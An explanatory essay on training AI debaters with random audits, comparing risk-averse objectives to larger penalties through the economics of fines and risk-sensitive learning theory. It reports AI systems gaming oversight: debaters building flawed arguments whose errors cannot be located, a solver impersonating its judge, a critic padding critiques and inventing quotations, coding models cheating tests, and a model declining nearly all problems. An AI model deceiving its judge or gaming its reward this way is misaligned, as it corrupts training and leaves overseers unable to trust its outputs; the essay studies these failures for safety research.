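# Risk-averse training objectives as a substitute for larger penalties when AI debaters are audited

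## Debate, audits and the case for risk-averse training

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two language models argue over an answer, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict is the reward the models learn from. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. They reasoned that a person who cannot verify a whole solution might still verify one disputed step, and that two able opponents, each trying to win, would lead the judge to the step that matters. If lies are harder to defend than truths, a model that learns to win debates also learns to be honest.

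Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large change to some software. A second model reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to an outside library, and the remaining disagreement is about which version of that library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

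All this assumes that somebody in the debate can find the step that matters.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, a 2020 account of experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where the error lies. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues in two steps that there is no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these steps must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no one knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

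In formal logic, the trick can be repeated to any depth. Each round replaces every claim with two claims, and if the original claim was false, exactly one of the two is false. After ten rounds, one false claim has become an argument with 1,024 steps and a single error, so a judge who checks one step at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot locate the error. The judge hears one side say that an error is unlikely and the other say that there must be one, which is also what the judge hears when a dishonest debater attacks a long, correct proof. Distrusting all long arguments would not solve this, because honest arguments can be long too. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, one honest answer to a physics question already had about thirty steps with less than half of it written out. In the usual protocols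 a debater must identify a flaw to win, so obfuscation lets a dishonest debater force a draw, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

A *debater* is a model trained by reinforcement learning to win a judge's verdict by argument. Here, an argument is *flawed* if it persuades the judge but contains an error that the opponent cannot locate. It is *sound* if all its steps are correct, whether or not it wins.

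Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a partial remedy for obfuscation. One debater (the prover) breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover then finds little to correct and gains almost nothing from obfuscation. However, honest provers can count on winning only if they can break their case into subclaims they can answer, and only if the conclusion does not depend on small changes in the subclaims' probabilities, a condition called stability. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability. Buhl and colleagues point out that when stability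 fails, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

These guarantees also apply to ideal play, which training may not reach. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover-estimator games and saw them settle into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses of the estimator. It seems prudent to assume that some flawed arguments will get through.

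### Where debate training stands

The best evidence on debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., August 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict replaces a human one, and reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting mistakes in how the judge awards it. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both a solver, which proposed a solution, and a critic, which attacked it. A smaller model, which the team kept fixed during training, judged each debate by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

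For comparison, the team trained one solver with the judge alone and no critic, and another on the true answers. Peak accuracy on fresh problems was 72.6% with the lone judge, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the true answers. That gain of about two percentage points is small, and the team put more weight on what happened after the peak. With the lone judge, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned, among other things, to insert passages impersonating the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its outputs. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

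That is encouraging, but it is only weakly relevant to flawed arguments. Accuracy is measured by final answers, so a solution with a wrong step still counts as correct if its answer happens to be right.

The critic hacked the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the team had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. Even under the limit, the critic resorted to bold type and capital letters, and against a deliberately weakened judge it made up quotations. A critic with only 150 words also may not have room to explain a subtle error. Preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open challenge, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

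In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens, far too much for a person to judge each time. They propose that people instead design the rules of debate and "perform audits of the results".

An audit here is an expensive check, such as an expert going through every step, that is run on a random share of debates and finds flaws the judge missed. There is a good theoretical reason to use audits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training against a fixed automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. They proved that the complete training record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers contain errors, so no monitor can detect the errors from the record alone. A frozen judge is in much the same position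 when the opponent cannot locate the flaws either. Audits supply the missing information, but Moya and colleagues add that audits reduce errors only when the correction they produce outweighs the pressure toward errors from the checker's own reward.

### What it takes to deter a learner

That depends on how a debater learns. The standard method is the policy gradient. For a question x the debater writes several arguments y₁, y₂ and so on, and each earns a reward. Subtracting the group's average reward from an argument's own reward gives its advantage Aᵢ, which is positive if the argument beat the average. Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

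Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes yᵢ in answer to x, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest. This is the form in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study the effect of audits. Arguments that beat the average become more likely and the others become less likely.

This process does not require the debater to know that audits exist, or to weigh gains against the chance and severity of punishment as an offender does in Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's logic to training, but counts a signal as incentivising a behaviour only when it locally raises the probability of that behaviour. Likewise, a penalty deters flawed arguments only if the rewards on the arguments the debater actually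 samples make flawed ones less likely, so a penalty that never appears in the sample has no deterrent effect, however large it is.

Now suppose that a flawed argument earns 1 if nobody audits it, that a sound argument earns a sure 0.8, and that the audit rate p is 1%. Flawed arguments earn more because the debater can shape them purely to persuade. When an audit finds a flaw, the debate scores −F in place of its ordinary reward, and F is the penalty. A flawed argument then earns (1 − p)·1 − pF on average. A *risk-neutral* objective, the usual one, maximises average reward, and it stops favouring flawed arguments when

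(1 − p)·1 − pF ≤ 0.8.

With p at 1%, this becomes 0.99 − 0.01F ≤ 0.8, so F must be at least 19. At exactly 19 the two kinds of argument tie, and a higher penalty favours sound ones. The threshold rises quickly as audits become rarer. An audit rate of 10% needs a penalty of only 1, while a rate of 0.1% needs 199. If audits catch only half of the flaws they look at, a 1% rate is equivalent to 0.5% and the penalty has to be 39.

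The condition is easier to read as p(1 + F) ≥ 0.2, where p is the audit rate and F is the penalty. The left side is the audit rate times what a caught argument loses, which is the 1 it would have earned plus the penalty. The right side is what a flawed argument gains over a sound one. Agarwal and colleagues define a "deterrence margin" in the same way, as the probability of an audit times the gap in reward, minus the gain from misbehaving.

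*Deterrence per audit* is the total advantage of flawed over sound arguments that each audit cancels. If flawed arguments gain 0.2 per debate and one debate in a hundred is audited, that audit has to cancel an advantage of 20. For a risk-neutral learner, one audit cancels exactly 1 + F, so the only way to increase deterrence per audit is to raise the penalty F.

### Why not simply raise the penalty?

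A penalty of F = 19 is easy to set in a training script, but training the learner with it causes problems.

Suppose a group contains sixteen arguments on one question, eight flawed and eight sound, with F at 19. In 92% of such groups, no audit touches a flawed argument. The average reward is 0.9 and each flawed argument is 0.1 above it, so the update makes flawed arguments more likely. In nearly all the remaining groups, an audit catches just one flawed argument. The average drops to −0.35, and the caught argument is 18.65 below it. The seven flawed arguments that escaped are now 1.35 above the average, still ahead of the sound ones at 1.15. Over very many groups these effects cancel, as the threshold implies. In any short stretch of training, though, most updates push the debater slightly toward flawed arguments, and an occasional update pushes it sharply away from one of them. When Wang,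 Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, audited 2% of samples at random and heavily fined the audited samples whose reward far exceeded their true quality, advantages fell as low as −28.7 and a few fined samples dominated each update.

Some training algorithms reduce such jolts by dividing every advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, but this also limits the effect of a penalty. Li and colleagues proved that, with this division, the advantage of a single outlier in a group of K cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of sixteen. The caught argument in the example has already reached that floor at F = 19. In a group without an audit, the rewards are close together, so the division magnifies the lead of each flawed argument from 0.1 to about 0.97. Added up over the eight flawed arguments, an unaudited group pushes them up by nearly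 8, while a group with one catch pushes them down by at most 2. Since there are about twelve unaudited groups for every audited one, training favors flawed arguments overall, however large the penalty. Developers can remove the cap by leaving out the division, but the jolts then return.

One of Li and colleagues' runs suggests that the effect of heavy penalties may also fade. They trained a model on programming problems and audited a tenth of the answers that passed a weak test, focusing on the groups where they expected audits to have the most effect. An answer caught cheating received a reward of −11.5, compared with 3.5 for a pass. Cheating fell to 2% of outputs within twenty steps, but it rose above 10% again by step forty and kept climbing when they continued the run. This was one run on one task, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that heavy penalties stop working.

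The auditor will also sometimes be wrong. With F at 19, a debater that makes a sound argument loses 19.8 points if the audit is mistaken, as much as it would earn in almost 25 debates.

### The case for risk aversion

Instead of raising the penalty, it may be better to change what the debater maximises. A *risk-averse* objective ranks a sure reward above a gamble with the same average. Two versions are common. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Exponential utility uses every outcome but rescales rewards so that larger losses count disproportionately more.

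If the penalty F is 5 in the running example, a flawed argument still averages 0.94, so a risk-neutral debater will keep producing flawed arguments. But that average comes from a gamble that ends at −5 one time in a hundred, and a sufficiently risk-averse objective would rank the sure 0.8 higher. The penalty would stay modest and the audit rate would stay at 1%, but each audit would cancel more than the 6 points it cancels now.

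The argument needs four premises:

1. **Devaluation:** a rare large loss makes a flawed argument worth less to a risk-averse objective than to a risk-neutral one.
2. **No substitute:** a larger penalty could not do the same.
3. **Discovery:** the debater can learn this from the audits it actually gets.
4. **Low cost:** sound arguments lose little under the new objective.

Devaluation seems almost true by definition, at least when the loss is as simple as it is here. The others are less certain. A flawed argument in the example has only two outcomes, 1 and −F, so putting extra weight on the bad one may be equivalent to raising F. If it is, risk aversion provides no deterrence that a developer could not get by setting a larger F. Much of the proposal's interest therefore depends on whether the two are equivalent.

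Risk-averse training may fail to discover the audit penalty, because the objective can only reweight outcomes that have been sampled. At an audit rate of 1%, a batch with 64 flawed arguments contains no caught one more than half the time. In such a batch, the objective gives extra weight to other bad outcomes, which may well include sound arguments that lost.

This last possibility also threatens the claim that risk-averse training has little downside. The example gives sound arguments a guaranteed 0.8, but judges make mistakes, so a correct argument that is hard to follow is a gamble. A risk-averse objective might push a debater away from such arguments and toward safe, empty ones. Agarwal and colleagues saw an extreme case of this kind of retreat when they trained a coding model that could decline to answer. In a variant that rewarded declining, the model ended up declining nearly every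 problem. The reward caused this, not risk aversion, but the run shows how completely a model can settle on a safe reward when one is available.

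## How risk aversion changes the effect of fines on people

The idea that a risk-averse learner needs fewer audits comes from the economics of law enforcement. Police, courts and tax inspectors are expensive, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how a society should combine enforcement and fines.

### Becker's offender

Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and F the fine. The expected utility of offending is then

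pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U, the utility function, converts an amount of money into its value to the person. A higher p or a higher F lowers this sum, so either should reduce crime. A risk-neutral person cares only about average income, Y − pF, and would behave in the same way if the government halved the probability of conviction and doubled the fine.

Raising the probability of conviction, p, costs society much more than raising the fine, F, though. Convictions take up the time of police, judges and juries, and public spending on police and courts in the United States exceeded $3 billion in 1965. Becker assumed that a fine costs society about nothing, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. A government can therefore save money by checking less and fining more. If offenders are risk neutral, Becker concluded, the total loss is smallest when p is as close to zero as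 possible and F is high enough to make up for it. In 1973 the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summarized this as "hang offenders with probability zero", a phrase that Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) quote in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*.

Nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, make the argument with that limit in place. If a fine is below the offender's wealth, the state can raise it to the whole of that wealth and lower the probability of being fined until the expected fine pF is unchanged. Risk-neutral people behave as before, but enforcement costs less, so the original fine cannot have been the best one. The same reasoning supports replacing a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 1 with a 1% rate and a penalty of 19.

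### Why rare, severe fines deter cautious people more

A person is risk averse if their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. So each further unit they lose reduces their utility by more than the last.

Suppose someone has a wealth of 100 and their utility is the square root of their wealth, so it starts at 10. Suppose also that their gain from the offence is not money and can be measured directly in units of utility. A fine of 36 would leave them with 64 and a utility of 8, a loss of 2 units, so at a 25% chance of conviction the expected loss is 0.5. A fine of 75 would leave them with 25 and a utility of 5, so at a 12% chance the expected loss is 0.6. With a fine of 100 and a 9% chance, the expected loss is 0.9.

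The expected fine is 9 under all three policies, so a risk-neutral person would treat them the same. The risk-averse person would commit an offence worth 0.7 units under the first two policies but not under the third.

For Becker, risk aversion strengthened the case for rare, severe fines. If people are risk averse, lowering the probability of a fine (p) and raising its size (F) in proportion reduces crime as well as enforcement costs.

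### The cost of bearing risk

However, some people still offend, and they then bear a risk that they dislike. Becker's analysis does not count this burden. *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) does, and proves that the best fine may then be below the maximum. Their later survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), sets out the key step in a general form.

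In the square-root example, suppose the government wants to raise the fine while keeping the expected loss from offending at 0.5 units.

| Fine | Chance of paying it | Average payment | Sure loss that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25% | 9 | 9.75 |
| 75 | 10% | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 9.75 |

Deterrence is the same in every row, and people who offend anyway are always as badly off as if they had lost 9.75 for certain. But the government collects an average of 9 from each offender in the first row and only 5 in the last. Larger fines hurt more per unit, so as the fine rises, the probability of conviction needed to keep deterrence constant falls by a larger proportion, and the average payment shrinks. Nobody receives the difference, and taxpayers must make up the lost revenue. Raising the fine from 75 to 100 loses 2.5 in revenue per offender, so it is worthwhile only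 if halving the conviction rate saves more than that. If it saves less, the best fine is below the maximum.

The case for fines below the maximum depends on some people paying them. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a fine applies only to those who break a standard, and enforcement is strong enough to make everyone comply, nobody bears any risk and the maximum fine is best again. If enforcers sometimes make mistakes, however, people who comply still risk a fine, just as an audit may wrongly penalise a debater for a sound argument.

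The 1979 argument concerned acts that are sometimes worth committing, such as breaking a contract when performance would cost more than it is worth. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extended it to acts that society would like to stop altogether, such as tax evasion. Stopping everyone may cost too much, and the people who still commit the act bear the risk of being fined.

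In one of Kaplow's examples, risk aversion lowers both the best fine and the best detection rate. Each person has a wealth of 12 and can commit an act that does harm of 1. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from the act, and the tenth would gain 1. Deterring everybody would take a detection rate of about 4% and cost more than 0.94 per person, so it is better to deter only those who would gain 0.1. If people are risk neutral, the best policy is the maximum fine of about 12 with a detection rate of 0.83%. If they are risk averse, it is a fine of 9.84 with a detection rate of 0.6%, even though a fine of about 11.9 is feasible.

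Risk aversion means that a government can get the same deterrence from fewer checks, but it doesn't follow that it should make fewer. When Kaplow made enforcement much cheaper, the best policy for risk-averse people was to deter everyone, with the maximum fine and a detection rate of about 4%, nearly five times the risk-neutral rate. The extra checks were worth their cost because, with everyone deterred, nobody bore the risk of a fine.

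### Certainty against severity

All of this assumes that offenders are risk averse, but the evidence often suggests that they seek risk. Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment, and many judges and criminologists have agreed. In modern terms, their claim is that a 1% increase in the probability of punishment reduces crime more than a 1% increase in its severity. Becker cited estimates for seven kinds of felony in the United States that usually showed this pattern.

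In Becker's model, if certainty deters offenders more than severity does, offenders must like risk. A 1% increase in the probability of a fine, p, lowers the expected utility of offending by 1% of p[U(Y) − U(Y − F)], where Y is income and F is the fine. A 1% increase in F lowers it by about 1% of pF·U′(Y − F), where U′(Y − F) is the slope of the utility function at the income left after the fine. Dividing both by pF leaves two slopes to compare: the average slope between Y − F and Y, and the slope at Y − F. A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, so it is steepest at the lower income, and severity should matter more. With the fine of 36 above, raising the probability by 1% adds 0.0050 to the expected loss of utility, and raising the fine by 1% adds 0.0056. Certainty matters more only if the function is convex, which means that the person prefers a gamble to receiving its average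 for certain.

This conclusion made many economists uncomfortable, since other research finds that law-abiding people tend to be risk averse. The evidence is also less settled than Beccaria suggested. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, cite several studies that favour certainty, but they also cite Friesen (2012), which criticises two of those studies and reaches the opposite conclusion.

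Mungan and Klick's own reply is that Becker's model lets offenders keep their gains. A thief who gets caught usually has to give back what was stolen. If the gain is g and the thief loses a share k of it on being caught, the average return for a risk-neutral thief is

g − pkg − pF.

Raising the probability of being caught increases both the expected fine and the expected loss of the stolen gain, while raising the fine increases only the expected fine. Suppose the gain is 30, the thief loses all of it when caught, the fine is 60 and the probability is 10%. Raising the probability to 11% costs the thief 0.9 on average, and raising the fine to 66 costs 0.6. The probability therefore has more effect than the fine even though the thief is indifferent to risk, and Mungan and Klick prove that the same can hold for a thief who is slightly risk averse. Losing even part of the gain increases the effect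 of the probability relative to that of the fine. Prison can have a similar effect when the loot isn't recovered, because it delays the thief's enjoyment of it.

Audited debates impose full forfeiture, since a caught argument scores −F instead of its ordinary reward. With an audit rate p of 10% and a penalty F of 1, audits cancel an advantage of p(1 + F) = 0.20. Raising the audit rate by a tenth increases this to 0.22, while raising the penalty by a tenth increases it only to 0.21. A risk-neutral debater would therefore respond twice as strongly to an increase in the audit rate as to a proportionally equal increase in the penalty. Anyone comparing the two effects in trained models needs to account for this before concluding that the models seek risk. With a penalty of 19, the difference almost disappears.

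Another explanation is that people weight outcomes by distorted probabilities, as in rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, the two main alternatives to expected utility. CVaR is an extreme form of this weighting. Mungan and Klick report a 1997 result by Neilson and Winter that a person with rank-dependent utility can be risk averse and still respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity.

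Whether this explains the evidence depends on the shape of the distortion, and the usual shape is not promising. One curve that Dhami and al-Nowaihi use for illustration gives a probability p the weight

w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)).

A 1% chance of punishment then gets a weight of about 12%, and a 0.1% chance about 7%. Checking a tenth as often reduces the weight by less than 40%, so people who weight probabilities this way respond weakly to changes in the chance of punishment when it is rare. On this curve, the weight changes by a larger percentage than the probability only when punishment is already more than about 78% likely. Dhami and al-Nowaihi also prove that Becker's conclusion holds under both theories, so that if utility has no lower bound, a large enough fine deters crime however small the chance of paying it. On balance, probability weighting therefore favors rare, severe fines.

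### People with different amounts to lose

People also differ in how much they lose when caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies applicants who can either meet a standard honestly or fake it. In its running example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6 and inflating a statement of assets costs 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses 2 in total from the lost acceptance and the penalty. At an audit rate of 5%, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

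Faking saves this applicant 0.4 before any audit, so a 20% audit rate is just enough to deter it. For someone who would lose 4 if caught, 10% is enough. A single audit rate therefore deters those with the most to lose and leaves the others faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when audits are costly, the best uniform rate typically deters only some people, because deterring the next few would cost more than it is worth, so some remaining cheating does not mean the audits have failed.

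Their applicants are risk neutral and respond only to the audit rate multiplied by the loss, so this result doesn't depend on differences in attitudes to risk. It also applies to a single debater if the advantage of flawed arguments varies between questions. At an audit rate of 1% and a penalty of 19, audits cancel an advantage of 0.2 on every question, which is more than enough for some questions and too little for others.

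### Where the analogy breaks

A government cannot choose how risk-averse its citizens are, and their wealth limits how much it can fine them. Risk aversion is useful to the government largely because of that limit. Once a fine takes everything an offender owns, the government cannot raise it, but a risk-averse person will still fear it more than a risk-neutral one.

In the square-root example, the expected loss from offending was p[U(w) − U(w − F)], where w is wealth. A government can change only p and F, but the developer of an AI debater can also change U by choosing the training objective. The developer can therefore make a caught argument count for more by raising the penalty or by changing the objective. Unlike a fine, the penalty is not limited by wealth, although very large penalties disrupt training.

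Polinsky and Shavell recommend moderate fines, as does Kaplow, because people suffer from bearing risk, and that suffering is a harm in itself. If an AI debater has no welfare at stake, exposing it to a rare large penalty does harm only if it changes what the debater learns to write, for instance by driving it away from sound arguments that might lose. The economists' argument therefore does not apply to debaters, and a developer who prefers a moderate penalty needs a reason based on the penalty's effect on training.

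## Exponential utility and its equivalence to a larger penalty

A developer who wants a risk-averse debater has to choose a utility function for it. A standard choice in reinforcement learning is exponential utility, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied to sequential decisions in 1972. It replaces a reward r with

u(r) = (1 − e^(−βr))/β,

where β is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the same function with the sign of β reversed. Its value at zero is 0 and its slope there is 1, so small rewards and small losses keep roughly their ordinary value. Gains can never be worth more than 1/β, while losses grow without limit. At β = 1, each further unit of loss counts about 2.7 times as much as the one before, so losses of 1, 2 and 3 become 1.7,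 6.4 and 19.1.

A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the debater's preferences as multiplying β by ten.

### The certainty equivalent

Average utility is hard to read because it is not in units of reward. The certainty equivalent is: it is the sure reward that has the same utility as a gamble has on average. Setting u(C) equal to the average of u(R) and solving for C gives

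C = −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βR)],

where R is the reward from a debate, E is the average over debates and log is the natural logarithm. When β is small, this is close to

E[R] − (β/2) · Var(R),

an expansion that Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use to explain the role of β. To a first approximation, β is a price on variance, and as β goes to zero the objective becomes the ordinary average.

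The approximation is poor for rare, large losses. With an audit rate of 1% and a penalty of 5, a flawed argument earns an average reward of 0.94, with a variance of about 0.36. At β = 1 the approximation puts its certainty equivalent at 0.76, but the exact value is −0.61, far below the sure 0.8 of a sound argument. A β of about 0.35 is enough to rank the sound argument first. The devaluation premise therefore holds, because exponential utility makes a small risk of a large penalty much less attractive.

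### A penalty schedule in another notation

The trouble is with the premise that a larger penalty could not do the same. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the debater with the highest certainty equivalent is also the one with the highest average of u(R). But u(R) is just a number that a program can compute from the reward of each debate. Maximising exponential utility is therefore ordinary average-reward training on a transformed reward, and a penalty of F enters that training as a penalty of

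(e^(βF) − 1)/β.

In the running example, β = 1 turns the 1 for an uncaught flawed argument into 0.6321 and the 0.8 for a sound one into 0.5507. At the 1% audit rate, the objective stops favouring flawed arguments when

0.99 × 0.6321 − 0.01 × (e^F − 1) ≤ 0.5507.

So e^F − 1 must be at least 7.51, which means F must be at least 2.14. A risk-neutral debater needs a penalty of 19. Other values of β give the following thresholds.

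| β | Penalty needed (F) | Penalty after transformation | Gap between 1 and 0.8 after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 19 | 19 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 7.5 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.9 | 0.033 |

These figures follow from the definitions alone, without any experiment.

After the transformation, 7.5 is well below 19 because the transformation also shrinks what a flawed argument has to gain, from 0.2 to 0.0814, so the difference is not a saving from risk aversion. At an audit rate of 1%, the loss from being caught must be 100 times the gain, which is 20 for the risk-neutral debater and 8.14 at β = 1.

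The two training problems are identical. Average-reward training favours the same arguments if a developer multiplies all rewards by the same positive number or adds the same constant to them. If we multiply the transformed rewards by 2.46 and then add a constant so that 0.6321 becomes 1 again, 0.5507 becomes 0.8 again and the penalty becomes −19.

The same holds for deterrence per audit. With a penalty of 2.14, one audit cancels an advantage of 3.14 for a risk-neutral debater and, in the same units, an advantage of 20 for a debater with β = 1. Raising the penalty to 19 would let one audit cancel an advantage of 20 for the risk-neutral debater too.

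Under exponential utility, the stated penalty grows more slowly as audits become rarer. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the risk-neutral threshold is 199, while the threshold at β = 1 is 4.4. Each tenfold cut in audits adds about 2.3 to the stated penalty at β = 1. The transformed penalty, however, still grows about tenfold, from 7.5 at a 1% audit rate to 81 at 0.1%.

If the judge's verdict is simply a win worth 1 or a loss worth 0, there is an exact conversion. A debater with exponential utility and a penalty of F has the same incentives as a risk-neutral debater with a penalty of

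F′ = (e^(βF) − 1)/(1 − e^(−β)).

With more than two ordinary rewards, the transformation also changes the intermediate ones. Suppose the reward is the judge's share of votes, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. At β = 1, half the votes are worth 62% as much as all of them. That can matter for sound arguments whose rewards vary, but a developer could also write the transformed values into the reward function.

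None of this depends on the exponential shape, because any utility function turns each reward into another number that average-reward training can use directly. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, rely on a related feature of the exponential objective called independence, which means that if one gamble ranks above another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that, given some milder conditions, an objective has this property only if it ranks gambles by the average of some function of the outcome. A risk-averse objective would therefore have to violate independence, as conditional value at risk does, to do something no reward schedule can.

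The equivalence is cleanest for one question and one reward per debate. If the debater earns rewards at several points, the transformation applies to their total, so no fixed penalty for each round reproduces it. If a developer computes a certainty equivalent for each question and averages them, some questions weigh more in training than others, though the ranking of arguments on any one question stays the same. Within those limits, exponential utility is equivalent to a penalty schedule, so the "no substitute" premise is false for it.

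### The same spikes in the gradient

A developer might still hope that exponential utility would give smoother training, given how badly large explicit penalties disrupt it. The policy gradient for average reward is E[R ∇ log π(y | x)], with π as before. Replacing R with u(R) splits the expression into a constant part and an exponential part. The constant part vanishes because the probabilities of all arguments sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero. What remains is

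−(1/β) · E[e^(−βR) ∇ log π(y | x)].

Each debate lowers the probability of its argument with a weight of e^(−βR), where R is the reward. Once training subtracts the group average, arguments with below-average weights become more likely. At β = 1 and a penalty of 2.14, the weight is 0.37 for a flawed argument that goes undetected, 0.45 for a sound argument and 8.5 for a flawed argument that is caught.

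In the earlier group of eight flawed and eight sound arguments, each flawed argument gets an advantage of 0.041 if no audit finds a flaw. If an audit catches one, that argument's advantage is −7.6, about 186 times as large in magnitude. With an explicit penalty of 19, the advantages were 0.1 and −18.65, which is about the same ratio. Exponential utility therefore makes training no smoother than the explicit penalty does. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) also warns that gradient estimates proportional to the exponentiated return can make learning numerically unstable.

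*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient of the certainty equivalent itself, which divides each weight by the average weight. If that average covers all the debates the model might produce, the division only changes the step size. If it covers one group of sixteen, the division also limits the spike, since no argument can have more than sixteen times the average weight. In the example, the caught argument now gets −8.3 and a flawed argument in a group without a catch gets 0.1, a ratio of 83. But the rare catches no longer outweigh the frequent small gains, so training favours flawed arguments at a penalty that should have deterred them. At β = 1, no larger penalty reverses this.

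### How much experience exponential utility requires

Researchers have also studied how quickly an algorithm can learn under exponential utility. They usually assume episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and measure regret, which is the gap between the certainty equivalent of the best policy and that of the policy the learner used, summed over K episodes.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on some problems every algorithm has a regret that grows exponentially in β times the horizon H. In its corrected form, the lower bound is, up to a constant factor,

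((e^(βH/2) − 1)/β) · √(K log K).

The certainty equivalent always lies between 0 and H, so the exponential factor is not an artefact of inflated units.

The hard problem for a risk-averse learner has two options, each of which gives a reward of H almost every time and 0 otherwise. The worse option gives 0 with probability e^(−βH), and the better one does so slightly less often. In the average of e^(−βR), a reward of 0 has weight 1 and a reward of H has weight e^(−βH), so the rare zeros count for about as much as all the successes combined. To compare the options, the learner has to wait for zeros, and when βH is 10 it sees about one zero in every 22,000 attempts.

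Later work mostly narrowed the gap between what algorithms achieve and what is possible. The 2020 upper bounds contained an extra factor exponential in βH², because an estimation error could grow by e^(βH) at each of the H steps. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor by working with exponentiated values throughout. Liang and Luo matched their result by a different method and found an error in the 2020 lower bound, which had √(T log T), where T is the total number of steps, although the proof supports only √(K log K). Their sharper lower bound covers only risk-seeking learners. Xu and colleagues gave a lower bound for risk-averse learners, which also rises with the number of states and actions and contains a factor of e^(βH/3).

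Other results bound the number of episodes a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Until recently, the lower bound grew as e^(βH) and the best upper bound as e^(2βH). *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) closed that gap for a risk-averse learner, up to logarithmic factors, and replaced H in the exponent with the largest total reward an episode can produce. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) removed the exponential gap for problems with no fixed end, where the learner can query a simulator.

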